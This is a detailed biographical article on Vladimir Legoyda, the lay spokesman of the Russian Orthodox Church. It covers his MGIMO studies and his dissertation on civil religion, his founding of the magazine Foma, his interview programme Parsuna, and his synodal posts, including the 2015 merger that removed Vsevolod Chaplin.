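# The career of Vladimir Legoyda, editor of Foma and spokesman of the Russian Orthodox Church

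## Education and teaching at MGIMO

Vladimir Romanovich Legoyda (also commonly spelled Legoida; born 8 August 1973) is a Russian journalist and university teacher who runs the media work of the Russian Orthodox Church, although he is not a priest. As of late 2026, he chairs the Church's Department for Church-Society and Media Relations, heads the department of media communications at MGIMO, a state university in Moscow, and edits *Foma*, an Orthodox magazine he co-founded. *Дни рождения* (2026), a birthday column in the Moscow business daily Kommersant, listed all three posts on the day he turned 53.

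The Moscow Patriarchate is the Russian Orthodox Church as an institution, and Patriarch Kirill has headed it since 2009. The Holy Synod, a body of bishops chaired by the Patriarch, governs between the Church's councils and appoints the heads of its central offices. These offices are called synodal departments and are comparable to government ministries. Legoyda is a layman, a church member not ordained as a deacon, priest or bishop. In 2009 the Synod made him the first layman to head a synodal department. MGIMO, the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, is the Russian Foreign Ministry's university. Its rector, Anatoly Torkunov (2025), describes it as the national leader in training diplomats and in international research.

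### From Kostanay to Moscow

Legoyda grew up in Kostanay, a city in northern Kazakhstan, then a Soviet republic. He finished School No. 10 there in 1990 with a gold medal, the Soviet award for top marks. He then went to Moscow to study international journalism at MGIMO, and was in his second year when the Soviet Union broke up.

The university was soon very short of money. In *Anatoly Torkunov*, an interview Legoyda conducted years later, the rector recalled a decade with practically no public funding. Tiles fell on students' heads, though nobody was hurt. Teachers left for better wages, including language teachers, since the country's new foreign contacts had created demand for interpreters. MGIMO began to charge fees, which Torkunov called a forced measure. Applicants kept coming, and he recalled that 60 to 70 per cent of them had gold medals. If that figure also holds for 1990, Legoyda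 was a fairly typical candidate.

Torkunov also spoke of a spiritual void in the 1990s and of a close Orthodox community at the university, which he credited to two colleagues, Alexei Salmin and Alexei Shestopal. Several professors came to him with a plan for a church on the campus, and the Patriarch signed the decree of blessing while the MGIMO delegation was still in the room. So a believing student at the Foreign Ministry's university would soon have met others. Yet Legoyda does not mention this community when he explains how he came to believe.

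In the summer of 2022, Literaturnaya Gazeta, a Moscow literary newspaper, asked Legoyda what had brought someone from a non-religious family to faith. He described an ordinary Soviet home and began his explanation with the novels of Dostoevsky, Tolstoy and Leskov. At the end of the 1980s, he became absorbed in the Russian religious thinkers whom the Soviet state had banned and the journal *Voprosy filosofii* ("Questions of Philosophy") had started to print. The most important to him was Semyon Frank (1877–1950), whom the Bolsheviks expelled from the country in 1922. Legoyda singled out two of Frank's books from the 1920s. In *The Collapse of the Idols*, Frank describes how his generation lost its faith in revolution, then in politics, in culture and in abstract moral ideals. In *The Meaning of Life*, he argues that no outward cause can make a life meaningful unless life already has its meaning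 in God. The books would understandably appeal to a student watching the Soviet order fall apart, though Legoyda did not draw that connection in the interview.

Until then, Legoyda's religion had been limited to reading. He encountered what he calls practical Orthodoxy, the life of an actual parish, in the United States, where he spent the 1993–94 academic year as an exchange student. He went to church because he was looking for something Russian abroad. This is his own recollection nearly thirty years later, but the dates are consistent, since he says elsewhere in the same conversation that he has been trying to live as a Christian for almost three decades, which would mean he began around the exchange year.

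Legoyda names three people as his main teachers. The first was Vyacheslav Dyakov, from Kostanay, though Legoyda does not say what Dyakov taught him. Another was Father Herman (Podmoshensky), a Russian émigré priest. His father was executed by firing squad, his mother had to leave the country, and he reached America by way of Europe. He and an American monk, Seraphim (Rose), founded a monastery at Platina, California, that is now well known among Orthodox readers. Legoyda does not say when he met Father Herman, but it was most likely during his exchange year.

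Yuri Vyazemsky had the longest influence of the three. He heads MGIMO's department of world literature and culture, and he created and presents *Umniki i umnitsy* ("Clever Boys and Clever Girls"), a television contest in which school pupils compete for admission to the university. Legoyda says he pestered Vyazemsky from his first year on, and that the two became friends and are now practically family. Other graduates of the period remember Vyazemsky with similar warmth. Maria Zakharova, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, finished the same faculty in 1998, two years after Legoyda, so the two studied journalism there at the same time. *Захарова назвала Вяземского звездой своего курса в МГИМО* (Kondrateva, 2026) reports that she told Vyazemsky on his own programme that he had been the star of her course, though a guest's compliment to the host is weak evidence.

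### The dissertation on civil religion

Legoyda graduated in 1996 and stayed on to do research. In 2000 he defended a 242-page dissertation for the degree of candidate of political sciences, the lower of Russia's two research degrees and roughly equivalent to a PhD. Judging by its title, the dissertation is about the symbols and rituals of American politics, old and new, particularly what scholars call civil religion. Vyazemsky supervised it under his legal surname, Simonov.

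Civil religion is the set of symbols and rituals a state uses to give its politics a sacred meaning without an established church. For example, a president who ends a speech with "God bless America" isn't speaking for a particular denomination, so listeners from almost any denomination can agree.

The phrase "civil religion" comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In *The Social Contract* (1762) he proposed that a state needs a short civic creed: a God exists, there is a life to come, the just will be happy and the wicked will suffer, the social contract and the laws are sacred, and intolerance has no place. Citizens could believe whatever else they liked. The idea also draws on the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who argued in 1912 that a group gathering for its rites is in effect worshipping its own unity, which implies that a flag can serve the same purpose as a totem.

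The American sociologist Robert Bellah applied these ideas to the United States in his essay "Civil Religion in America", published in the journal *Daedalus* in the winter of 1967. In the sociologist Philip Gorski's summary, Bellah defined civil religion as the religious dimension of political life, and more exactly as a collection of beliefs, symbols and rituals that exists alongside the churches and is clearly distinct from them. To persuade the many readers who doubted that it existed, Bellah closely read the speeches and ceremonies of presidents from Washington to Johnson and showed that the same themes recurred. Presidents are so central to this argument that Christianity Today's *Civil Religion in America* (2008) describes them as the chief pastors of the nation's shared beliefs.

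Scholars still disagree about the purpose of civil religion. One definition in the Christianity Today article is the state's use of shared religious feelings and symbols "for its own purposes", which makes civil religion a tool of whoever governs. Bellah saw it more favourably, arguing that the American version placed the nation under a higher judgement, so that a citizen could appeal to it against the government of the day. The same inaugural address can support both readings.

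Russian interest in American civil religion came later and stayed small. *Развитие концепции «американской гражданской религии»* (Kasatkin and Bobrova, 2016) traces the concept from Rousseau and Durkheim through Bellah to the American researchers who studied it with quantitative methods. They found civil religion in ideas about the country's place in the world, beliefs about the origin and purpose of federal institutions, the notion that loyalty to the state is a way of knowing God, and reverence for the flag. For Russia, the paper singles out two people who defended dissertations on the topic, Legoyda in 2000 and Zadorozhnyuk in 2008. Zadorozhnyuk's was a longer work for the higher degree of doctor. Kasatkin and Bobrova were Legoyda's colleagues at MGIMO, one a lecturer and the other a master's student.

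In their abstract, they credit the Russian researchers as a group with showing how much the values of civil religion matter to the American state. They do not distinguish Legoyda's thesis from the other work or say whether he sided with Bellah or with those who see civil religion as a tool of government. The title of his dissertation shares the words "symbols" and "rituals" with Bellah's definition, which indicates his subject and vocabulary but does not show what he concluded.

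Kasatkin and Bobrova conclude that American civil religion still holds society together and keeps public debate away from ideological extremes. That conclusion now looks outdated, at least to some Americans. *In Trump, we have abandoned our civil religion* (2025), a Religion News Service commentary on the January 2025 inauguration, accuses the president of flouting the tenets that inaugural addresses traditionally express, among them moral seriousness and civic unity. The concept Legoyda chose in the 1990s is still in everyday use, though partly to name something people think they have lost.

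### Posts and teaching

Legoyda received the rank of docent, roughly equivalent to associate professor, in 2005. He headed MGIMO's department of international journalism from 2007 to 2009, the year he took over the Church's media office, and became a professor in 2013.

Kommersant described Legoyda in his current post, head of the department of media communications, in August 2026 but did not say when he was appointed. PIR Center's *Vladimir Legoyda*, an undated profile from a Russian think tank, lists him as a professor in Vyazemsky's department of world literature and culture. It also lists him as acting head of the Patriarch's press service, a job he received in September 2019, so he still used the older university title after that. The appointment therefore falls between September 2019 and August 2026. In mid-2022 Literaturnaya Gazeta introduced him only as a professor of MGIMO, in a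 paragraph that listed his other positions in full. This makes a date after mid-2022 somewhat more likely, but an editor's omission is weak evidence. He did not succeed his old teacher, since Kondrateva still names Vyazemsky as head of world literature and culture in late September 2026.

Legoyda's first degree was in journalism and his second in political science, but his professorship was in culture. In the 2022 interview, he answered a question about Russia and the West much as a lecturer in that field would. He said European culture has three foundations: Athens for philosophy, Rome for law and Jerusalem for Christianity. He added that the scheme was not his own. In his view, Russia has the philosophy and the Christianity, but with Roman law things "somehow didn't work out", and China shares none of the three.

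He then argued that the difference between Russia and the West is old, citing the *Tale of Bygone Years*, the medieval chronicle of early Rus. Its author wrote after the schism of 1054 divided the eastern and western churches, but describes Prince Vladimir choosing between Rome and Constantinople a century before, when the Church was still one. Legoyda infers that some fractures must have existed already. This inference is doubtful, because a chronicler who lived after the schism could easily have read the division of his own time back into Vladimir's. Legoyda's own remark about the date of the text points to that explanation.

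Legoyda is gloomy about his students. He told Literaturnaya Gazeta that the background knowledge a teacher can assume in students has changed fundamentally. In February 2022, when quotations from Sergei Bodrov Jr., a film star of the 1990s, were circulating on the Russian internet, his students did not know who Bodrov was. On another occasion he asked an applicant to name Dostoevsky's five great novels. When the applicant could not remember *The Brothers Karamazov*, Legoyda prompted him with the word "brothers", and he happily answered "The Brothers Strugatsky", naming two Soviet science-fiction writers instead of a novel.

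Legoyda worries more about history than about literature. He gives his students a passage by Frank and points out that it dates from 1917 but could have been written yesterday. They answer that they are talking about life while he is talking about books. He says that even 1996 is remote and barely intelligible to them, and that the time before they were born might as well not have existed. He calls this a catastrophe. Citing the view of Yuri Lotman, the Soviet scholar of literature and signs, that culture is memory, he concludes that forgetting is anti-culture.

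These are anecdotes, and teachers have long told similar ones. Torkunov, MGIMO's rector, told Legoyda that the Russian intelligentsia keeps lamenting that the next generation will be worse, and that he was not sure this was true. He found MGIMO's students no different in outlook from his own generation, and thought they spoke impressively. His favourite measure was the number who give blood each year, which is more than the visiting laboratory team can handle in a day. This does not directly contradict Legoyda, since a generous and articulate student may still never have heard of Bodrov. Torkunov did think that admissions needed to change. When Legoyda asked whether universities should bring back their own entrance examinations in place of the Unified State Exam, the national school-leaving test, he said they should, in the applicant's main subject and with cameras in the room.

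## Foma magazine and the television programme Parsuna

Legoyda was still a student when he decided to start a magazine, during the exchange year in America that brought him into parish life. *Патриарх Кирилл поздравил с 30-летием журнал "Фома"* (Spitsyna, 2026), an article in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, describes how this happened. In 1993 Legoyda met Orthodox Christians from the community that Father Herman and Seraphim Rose had founded. One of them, a monk named Justin, published a magazine for punks, *Death to the World* (Spitsyna gives the title as "Death and the World"). Legoyda had not seen religious journalism of this kind before. It convinced him that one could write about God in the language people actually speak, and he resolved to publish his own magazine before he left America.

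Legoyda came home in 1994 and says he met the journalist Vladimir Gurbolikov in 1995. In an interview for *Technological otherness in mediatization of religion* (Dushakova, 2025), a study of Foma by a researcher at the Russian State University for the Humanities, he recalled that Orthodox media practically did not exist at the time and that religious book publishers mostly issued reprints. He said that he and Gurbolikov wanted to read about the meaning of Orthodoxy in words a modern person would understand, but nobody was publishing that.

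Father Dimitry Dudko, a Moscow priest who had been imprisoned in Soviet camps, gave the project his blessing. He told the founders that they need not be a sea but should try to be at least a wave. The name came to a colleague called Katya in a dream. Foma is the Russian form of Thomas, the apostle who refused to believe in the resurrection until he could touch Christ's wounds, and Russians also use the name for any stubborn sceptic. The founders wanted readers to think of both meanings.

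Foma first came out in 1996 as a black-and-white almanac with a small print run. Publication soon stopped for several years, for reasons Dushakova does not explain. The magazine appeared every two months from 2004 and has been a monthly since 2005. Surovtseva's undated article *«Фома»: бумажный журнал и интернет-сайт* puts the print run of the colour monthly at 36,000 copies, which she considers decent by modern standards.

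### A magazine for doubters

Foma's subtitle is "an Orthodox magazine for doubters". It is meant for readers who are curious about religion but do not know the Church well. Dushakova points out that these readers have little in common except this uncertainty. Some want a plain explanation of a rite, while others just like podcasts or history and may not be religious at all.

The editors avoid arguing with other confessions. Legoyda sums up their programme as showing the beauty of Orthodoxy, which for him excludes exposés of sects and polemics with other faiths. Gurbolikov explained that people far from the Church see criticism of Catholics or Protestants as a simple fight over the flock, and then cannot see the spiritual reasons for the dispute. Foma may sometimes note where the Orthodox differ, but it does not base its case on those differences.

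Gurbolikov also endorses a motto from Radio Vera, an Orthodox station, about reaching people outside the Church while making sure that people inside it still regard you as their own. The magazine's covers show how hard this is. The early ones carried artistic images. The editors then put famous faces on the front, in what Legoyda calls a "glossy" period, and critics, whom he does not name, accused Foma of offering a "light version" of Orthodoxy. The editors later deliberately gave up the celebrities. The cover is now a play on words and pictures, unconnected to any article inside, and Legoyda treats it as a separate section of the magazine.

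Legoyda does not say the critics were right. He told Dushakova that the famous covers drew in readers and also made the actors on them feel responsible for the message they sent, even when working with other media. The second effect would be hard to check, and Legoyda is not a neutral source on it.

Mihailova (2018), in *Pravmir To Translate Articles from an Orthodox Journal for Doubting, Foma*, explains that Foma is not an official Church publication but has the approval of the Synodal Information Department, then the Church's media office. Legoyda chaired that department from 2009 to 2015, so the approval came from his own office. Dushakova expects Foma's content to stay close to the Church's official position because its founder is also the Church's spokesman.

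She describes Foma as having secular funding under a Church blessing, and thinks this makes it work more like ordinary media than the Church's own website does. She names no funders. Foma also gets some income from its audience. Its pages on the social network VK and the messenger Telegram link to a donation system, it charges for some of its online courses, and the team sells games and gifts on Russian marketplaces. One gift is a wooden cube with soil and unidentified seeds, which comes with the parable of the sower (Matthew 13:3–23) as its instructions.

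The Church has also contributed something. *Фома в дороге* (2018), a spin-off magazine whose title means "Foma on the Road", and the July 2022 issue of Foma's newspaper both appeared "with the support of" the Synodal department that Legoyda now chairs. Neither publication specifies whether the department provided money, distribution or only the use of its name. On Dushakova's account, "secular funding" is a fair description of the project as a whole, though perhaps not of every publication under the Foma name.

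Another criticism is that Orthodox media avoid covering conflicts within the Church. Dushakova cites the sociologist Elena Ostrovskaya, who noted this drawing on work by Hanna Stähle. Ostrovskaya was describing Orthodox media in general, but if her remark holds for Foma, the magazine has least to offer people whose doubts began with a quarrel or scandal in the Church.

The novelist Evgeny Vodolazkin, who is also a scholar of Old Russian literature, praised Foma in a birthday greeting to Legoyda, published in Kommersant in August 2026. He called the magazine successful both in the modern sense and in the Old Russian one, in which "success" meant above all usefulness. He added that calm, intelligent dialogue often matters much more than a stately monologue from the pulpit. Birthday greetings tend to be generous, but his description of the magazine's tone is close to what the founders say they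 were aiming for.

### Thirty channels and a scattered audience

The printed magazine is now a small part of Foma. Dushakova counted about 30 Foma channels on VK, Telegram, YouTube, RuTube and Dzen. The main VK page had 375,000 followers and the main Telegram channel just over 62,000. The sub-projects include *Raisovet*, a podcast in which people talk about pain and faith, and a series of one-minute animated films about Russian history. In another sub-project, the priest Igor Fomin reads letters by saints to help viewers calm down before bed.

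Dushakova chose Foma to test an idea about how media divide people. Traditionally, a newspaper could set its readers against outsiders by how it described those outsiders. She suggested that a project with many channels could divide people without such descriptions, by sending each group its own material on its own platform so that the groups would never meet. She called this "technological otherness".

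She started with a Telegram post of 12 May 2024 by Alexei Sokolov, executive director of the foundation that runs Foma, and followed the links between channels from there. In the post, Sokolov reported that Foma's audience had doubled in a year to about 10 million people a month. She and a colleague, N. Litvina, also interviewed Legoyda, Gurbolikov and Sokolov in 2024.

Each of Foma's leading sub-projects appears on several platforms, which link to one another. An older reader on Odnoklassniki, a social network popular with that generation, and a teenager on YouTube can therefore reach much the same material. The format varies by platform, with long articles suited to Telegram and short, emotional posts to VK. Dushakova concluded that Foma's many channels are a way of overcoming the division of its audience.

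This account of the editors' aims is convincing, but whether their approach works is less clear, because Dushakova studied the channels and the people who run them and did not survey the audience. Her interviews also suggest that many visitors see only a small part of Foma. Gurbolikov said that someone asks the search engine Yandex whether one may eat fish during Lent, for example, lands on the relevant page and never looks at the home page. The website gets several million visitors a month, but most searches are about prayers, psalms and commemorating the dead, which in his view does not reflect the magazine's real programme. Sokolov thought that people who come from social networks make a good audience for a modern publication, but those who come from search engines do not.

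Print has an advantage here because one issue covers very different subjects and a reader may go through all of them. Gurbolikov said that parents hand old issues down to their children. He also said that many people resell copies on Avito, a classified-advertisement site, which he took as a sign that they value the magazine. These sellers expect to find buyers, but they are also parting with their copies.

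When Sokolov spoke to Dushakova, most new people were finding Foma through YouTube's video recommendations. He knew the risks of relying on a Western platform but saw no good substitute, because VK played videos well enough but did not attract new people as YouTube did. In August 2025 he announced a Foma channel on Max, a messenger promoted by the Russian state.

As an example of the problem, Legoyda said that 500 Moscow schoolchildren had 409 favourite bloggers among them. A missionary or publicist who wanted to reach those children through the people they listen to would have to win over some 400 bloggers, and Legoyda said he did not have the resources. He added that society used to be divided into classes and estates and is now divided by where people get their information. He did not say where the blogger figures came from, so they illustrate the difficulty but cannot be relied on as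 a measurement.

Foma's overall audience has nevertheless grown quickly, by its own count. *Итоги года 2022* (2022), its review of that year, reported 3 million readers and viewers a month. Sokolov put the audience at 10 million in 2024, and Patriarch Kirill put it at more than 15 million in October 2026, when he congratulated the magazine on its thirtieth anniversary.

The latest figures come from a talk Sokolov gave in Pskov on 6 December 2026. The Pskov news agency PAI (2026) reported in *От охватов к вовлечённости* that he estimated the combined reach of all Foma's platforms at 15 to 17 million people, with a core audience of about one million. The combined figure probably counts people more than once if they follow Foma on several platforms, so the core audience is a better guide to how many people follow the magazine. Sokolov said that reach had long ceased to be the main measure, and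 that Foma now looks at how long and how actively people engage with it.

### Parsuna

Legoyda's television programme *Parsuna*, in which he interviews one person at a time, began on the Church's channel Spas on 11 March 2018. A parsuna is an early Russian type of portrait, painted in the style of an icon, and the word comes from the Latin *persona*. The opening titles explain this over a series of such portraits.

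Legoyda begins by asking guests what they would say about themselves, though the wording varies. *«Разговор с душой» в программе Владимира Легойды «Парсуна»* (Phillips-Pokhil, 2025), a conference paper by a master's student at Moscow State University, gives the question as "Who do you feel yourself to be here and now?" Elsewhere he asks for the most important thing a guest can say about himself at that moment. The question is meant to get guests to describe themselves by more than their job titles, and the answer often sets the theme for the rest of the conversation.

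When Literaturnaya Gazeta put the question to Legoyda himself in 2022, he replied, "So far it isn't really working out," and called this perhaps a kind of verdict on himself. He explained that what matters for a Christian is how one lives, not what one says. He repeated the answer with regret and, he said, without posing.

The main conversation has five parts: faith, hope, patience, forgiveness and love. In *Композиция как способ раскрытия образа героя*, a student paper on 85 episodes from 2018 and 2019, Rstakyan (2020) traces these parts to the prayer of the elders of Optina, a monastery famous for its spiritual advisers. The prayer ends by asking God to teach the speaker to pray, believe, hope, endure, forgive and love. The programme follows these verbs in order but has no separate part for "pray".

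Legoyda told Phillips-Pokhil, who interviewed him and analysed 34 episodes of Parsuna, that he wants to talk about the history of a person's soul and how it has changed. He distinguishes this from the history of the body, which ages, the history of the social mask, in which a student becomes a professor, and the history of success. He asks questions that have no ready, socially approved answer, such as "Who can be neither understood nor forgiven?" The guest has to think aloud, and Legoyda believes that this is when people reveal themselves. He compares the method to that of Socrates, who used questions to help people bring out a truth they already carried.

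Legoyda ends with a puzzle based on the well-known Russian phrase *kaznit nelzya pomilovat*, roughly "execute not pardon", in which the position of a comma decides whether a prisoner lives. He changes the verbs to suit his guest and asks where the punctuation should go. The film director Nikita Mikhalkov had to choose between filming and refraining, and his brother Andrei Konchalovsky between invading and stopping.

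Rstakyan found no pattern in the choice of guests and thought this allowed viewers to hear alternative points of view. Her own count gives some reason to doubt this. She lists 12 journalists, 11 clergy, 10 politicians, five scholars, four cultural figures, two entrepreneurs, two athletes, a chef and a prince. Of these 48 guests, 33 came from journalism, the Church or politics, the three fields in which Legoyda himself works. The list is incomplete, since there were 85 episodes, and actors and musicians, whom she mentions elsewhere, may account for much of the rest. It also does not show how many guests disagreed with Legoyda about religion.

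### An episode with his rector

Legoyda's conversation with Torkunov is almost certainly an episode of *Parsuna*, and it shows how the format works. The English version does not name the programme and leaves out most of Legoyda's questions, but it opens with his usual question, takes up the five themes in order and closes with the puzzle.

When asked to say something important about himself today, Torkunov described himself as a member of the Russian intelligentsia and admitted to its faults, above all worrying about and doubting everything. The part on faith covers the campus church and his habit, since youth, of visiting an Orthodox church wherever he travelled. Hope seems to be the theme when he recalls MGIMO's poverty in the 1990s. He imagined a comfortable life in Paris, perhaps at UNESCO, but turned down offers of work abroad because he would have been ashamed to leave. He had doubts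 at the time but has no regrets now.

The part on patience is easy to recognise, because Torkunov said he was becoming more fretful with age and could get worked up over nothing. He then recalled that his father, who had fought in a tank crew, and his mother loved sentimental war films but disliked the battle scenes, probably because they had lived through them. In what looks like the part on forgiveness, he told the story of Maria Spiridonova, a revolutionary who, by his account, demanded the harshest measures against the Romanovs, then spent some twenty years in prison herself and was shot in 1941. He concluded that people should not live by the evil inside them, however large their grudge.

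On the subject of love, Torkunov talked about teaching. He recalled a fellow student who developed an ulcer because he and a language teacher could not stand each other. As rector, Torkunov once dismissed an excellent researcher only because he could not relate to students. Legoyda asked whether he had ever had to expel the children of friends, and Torkunov said he had. When Legoyda asked whether the friends had forgiven him, Torkunov answered that he had later readmitted the students and that several had graduated with honours. He did not say directly whether he was forgiven, but his answer was more revealing than a general statement about fairness would have been.

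In the closing puzzle, which was about university entrance exams, Legoyda asked Torkunov where to put a full stop in "Can't bring it back". Torkunov chose "Can't. Bring it back."

The conversation also shows the limits of the method. Torkunov runs the university where Legoyda teaches, and in the published version Legoyda does not challenge him. He asks no follow-up question even when Torkunov claims that juries in tsarist Russia followed their consciences and let terrorists go free, which led to new attacks. Phillips-Pokhil sees Legoyda's reluctance to press guests as trust that an educated audience can work out what they leave unsaid. A less friendly viewer might say that he goes easy on them.

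Legoyda has also studied the programme as an academic. *Interpretation of the Concepts of Faith and Forgiveness in Religious Television Programs* (Legoyda, Shesterina and colleagues, 2022) compares what guests said about faith and forgiveness, two of the programme's five themes. Most agreed that faith saves, and they spoke of it as light, warmth, a blessing and work. They agreed less about forgiveness. Some found it harder to forgive themselves and others to forgive someone else, and they differed on whether forgiving is harder than asking to be forgiven. Nearly all thought life difficult without forgiveness. Legoyda chose the themes, asked the questions and helped interpret the answers, so the agreement about faith may partly reflect the setting, in which guests spoke to a Church official on an Orthodox channel.

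In the same year, Eksmo published his book *Parsuna*, whose subtitle describes it as revelations by well-known people about God, faith and personal matters. Legoyda also hosts a podcast, *Gathering Our Thoughts*, on the national network Channel One. RSUH reported that its acting rector and a deputy chairman of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, joined him on the podcast to discuss relations between Church and state.

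## Offices in the Church and seats on state councils

Legoyda was 35, and known mainly as the editor of Foma, when the Holy Synod put him in charge of the Church's media work on 31 March 2009. The Church had elected Kirill patriarch that January, and this was the first Synod meeting he chaired after his enthronement. Kirill had previously led the Department for External Church Relations for nearly 20 years (*Russian Orthodox pick Oxford-educated cleric for ecumenical post*, 2009). By then the department's work went well beyond diplomacy and included the Church's dealings with parliament and political parties at home.

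AsiaNews' *The Moscow revolution* (2009) describes how Kirill then divided up his old department. Its new head, Bishop Hilarion (Alfeyev), kept little more than Church diplomacy, and the Patriarch took direct control of the monasteries and parishes it had supervised. A new Department for Church-Society Relations, chaired by Archpriest Vsevolod Chaplin, who had worked with Kirill since 1990, became responsible for dealing with legislatures, parties, trade unions and cultural organisations. The Synod also created a Synodal Information Department and appointed Legoyda to head it.

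The American analyst Paul Goble (2009), in *Kirill Reorganizes the Moscow Patriarchate*, argued that the new Patriarch was dividing his former power base so that nobody else could use it, as he had, as a counterweight to the head of the Church. A layman suited that purpose well, since he has no diocese and cannot become patriarch. Another, simpler explanation is that Kirill wanted a journalist to deal with the press.

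### The media office, 2009–2015

The Information Department issued the Church's statements to the press and tried to make the work of its many local press offices consistent. In October 2009 its board met to discuss the Church's information strategy. RISU (2009), a Ukrainian religious news service, reported that Legoyda had invited Archpriest Georgy Kovalenko, his counterpart in the Ukrainian Orthodox Church, which was then a self-governing part of the Moscow Patriarchate. Kovalenko ran his own department in Kyiv, so Legoyda could not give him orders and had to coordinate with him.

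The department had more power over Orthodox publishers. In September 2010 the Patriarchate announced that, from September 2011, its distribution system would carry only media approved by the Information Department. According to The Moscow Times' *Orthodox Church to Ban Some Media* (2010), an outlet had to avoid corrupting the creed, contradicting the Church's official stance, or printing inaccurate or "ethically unacceptable" information. The rule covered newspaper stands that the Church owned and did not stop anyone from publishing. But for a small Orthodox paper that sold mostly in churches, a refusal could be nearly as bad as a ban. Legoyda's office now approved his own magazine and decided whether its rivals could be sold alongside it.

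The second of the three conditions was the broadest, because the Church's "official stance" covers everything on which the Church has taken a position. A publisher can check a fact or a point of doctrine, but Legoyda's department was itself one of journalists' main sources for the Church's position.

In the best-known embarrassment of these years, Russian bloggers noticed in 2012 that somebody had edited a Breguet watch worth at least $30,000 out of an official photograph of Kirill but had left its reflection on the polished table. The Church put the original picture back and apologised for the retouching. According to *US media picking up on high-profile Russian sacking* (2015), Chaplin dismissed the matter at the time as idle attention from the media.

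The retouching did more damage than the patriarch's expensive watch. The Church could have answered an argument about wealth in several ways, but a doctored photograph casts doubt on everything else its press offices publish. The affair also showed how blurred the division of labour was between the two departments. A faked picture on a Church website was plainly a media problem, yet the reply that reporters were still quoting three years later came from the head of the other department.

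### The merger of December 2015

By then Chaplin was the best-known churchman in Russia after the Patriarch, and far more outspoken than Legoyda. On 24 December 2015 the Synod removed him and merged the two departments under Legoyda. The Moscow Patriarchate's minutes, *ЖУРНАЛЫ заседания Священного Синода от 24 декабря 2015 года* (2015), give the reasons as streamlining the work, making it more effective and ending "parallel processes" in the synodal offices. The Synod thanked Chaplin for his years of dialogue with the authorities over laws on religious organisations. It also gave his seat on the Interreligious Council of Russia, where the country's main faiths meet, to Hilarion.

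The press service of the Information Department, Legoyda's side of the merger, publicly explained Chaplin's dismissal. Its announcement, translated in Russia Religion News' *RPTs EXPLAINS DISMISSAL OF ARCHPRIEST VSEVOLOD CHAPLIN* (2015), repeated the Synod's wording and added no criticism of Chaplin.

Chaplin did not believe the official reason. In an interview with the radio station Echo of Moscow the same day, translated as *Dismissed patriarchal spokesman explains dispute with patriarch* (2015), he said he knew of many Church offices much less efficient than his own. He had quarrelled with Kirill over the Church's tone towards the state, which he found too complimentary, and over the way Kirill ran the Church. By Chaplin's account, the Patriarch settled fundamental matters in corridors, took on more decisions than he could cope with and often gave his own view when a discussion had barely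 begun.

He went further three days later in Meduza's *Shakeup in patriarchate reveals disputes within church* (2015). He said superiors had warned him of a large reorganisation, but it affected two departments and only one director lost his job. He had wanted the Church to support pro-Russian Ukrainians more openly and to press the government harder to stop paying for abortions through compulsory medical insurance. He also said Kirill tolerated less and less disagreement.

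Ilya Zhegulev, who interviewed Chaplin for Meduza, was sceptical of this picture of a critic punished for his independence. He reminded Chaplin that he had called Vladimir Putin and Dmitry Medvedev's agreement to swap offices a profoundly moral act. Chaplin stood by that and said there was nothing to criticise in one man handing power to another without a fight. He objected to corrupt or immoral officials and to what he saw as timidity about Ukraine, but he did not criticise the Kremlin from a liberal position.

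Chaplin became more definite over time about who had wanted him out. In December he would not rule out that some government officials were involved. Four months later, International Business Times reported him as saying that he had lost his job because of a conflict with a top government figure. He also attacked Vyacheslav Volodin, then first deputy head of Putin's administration, as a man who could not bear objections. Chaplin may have learned more in the meantime, but he may also have preferred an explanation that made him seem more important.

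Sergei Chapnin, who edited the Patriarchate's official journal, also lost his job that month. AsiaNews' *Moscow Patriarchate, "fires" Archpriest Chaplin* notes that this happened a few days after he wrote that Kirill's was the only voice left in public and that everyone else was mostly silent. Chaplin disagreed with Chapnin ideologically, but thought that the Church had pushed both of them out for being too independent. In an article translated as Russia Religion News' *Commentary on personnel shakeup in patriarchate* (2015), the journalist Konstantin Eggert treated the two cases as symptoms of a crisis in a Church that had tied itself to the Kremlin's policy and now had to live with that policy's failure in Ukraine.

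The Synod's explanation is probably true but incomplete. Both offices spoke to the public for the Church, and the watch affair had shown that they overlapped. Efficiency explains why the Synod would merge them, but not why Chaplin had to leave altogether when he could have stayed on as a deputy. His work continued after he left. On 5 January 2016 Kirill appointed the Orthodox writer Alexander Shchipkov acting deputy head of the new department, and Interfax's *Orthodox scholar Shchipkov to be in charge of church, society liaison* (2016) describes his duties as relations with state bodies and non-governmental organisations, which Chaplin had handled before.

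Chaplin quickly lost his other posts too. RIA Novosti's *Archpriest loses powerful position* (2015) reports that on 29 December the World Russian People's Council, a forum linked to the Church, removed him as deputy head and urged him to show "restraint and Christian humility". By then he had given several angry interviews. In one, covered in Associated Press' *Ousted Russian Orthodox Church official assails Russian elites, urges free public discussion* (2015), he predicted that Kirill would soon be replaced. This second removal may therefore have been a response to the interviews, which makes it weaker evidence of why the Synod had acted on the 24th.

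There is no good evidence that Legoyda worked to bring his colleague down. When Meduza asked about a possible struggle over posts, Chaplin said he did not know of one and would not be offended if there had been. He said that friction with Legoyda was impossible in principle and that Legoyda "always avoids the least conflict". This was partly a criticism, since Chaplin thought that relations with the public should be frank and direct, and he complained that the Church's media offices now refused to answer most questions. He also sympathised with Legoyda for having to keep his own opinions to a minimum.

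### A larger department and the Patriarch's press service

The new Department for Church-Society and Media Relations took over most of the work of both offices. Chaplin's political and civic duties, as the Moscow Patriarchate describes them, extended throughout the Church's canonical territory, which includes most of the former Soviet Union. Besides managing media relations, Legoyda's department now had to follow draft laws and negotiate with the people who wrote them. The Synod moved dialogue with other religions to the Department for External Church Relations, and some other, unspecified functions to the Patriarch's press service.

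In January 2019 the department issued further guidance for dioceses and parishes, *Recommendations for work in social networks*, to help priests and parishioners preach online. It presented social media as a missionary tool with clear advantages over the preaching of earlier centuries, because a message travels faster and reaches more people. The popular services it listed included Facebook and Instagram, both of which Russia blocked in March 2022.

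Since 2011 Legoyda has also been secretary of the Supreme Church Council, which brings together the heads of the synodal departments under the Patriarch. The council met six times in 2015.

On 11 September 2019 Kirill dismissed the head of his press service, the priest Alexander Volkov, and made Legoyda acting head. Chaplin had named both men in 2015 as examples of the loyal people whose time had come. The appointment partly reversed the division of 2015, since Legoyda again oversaw whatever media work the Synod had then passed to the press service. The two offices remained separate, but Legoyda now spoke for the Church and managed the Patriarch's publicity.

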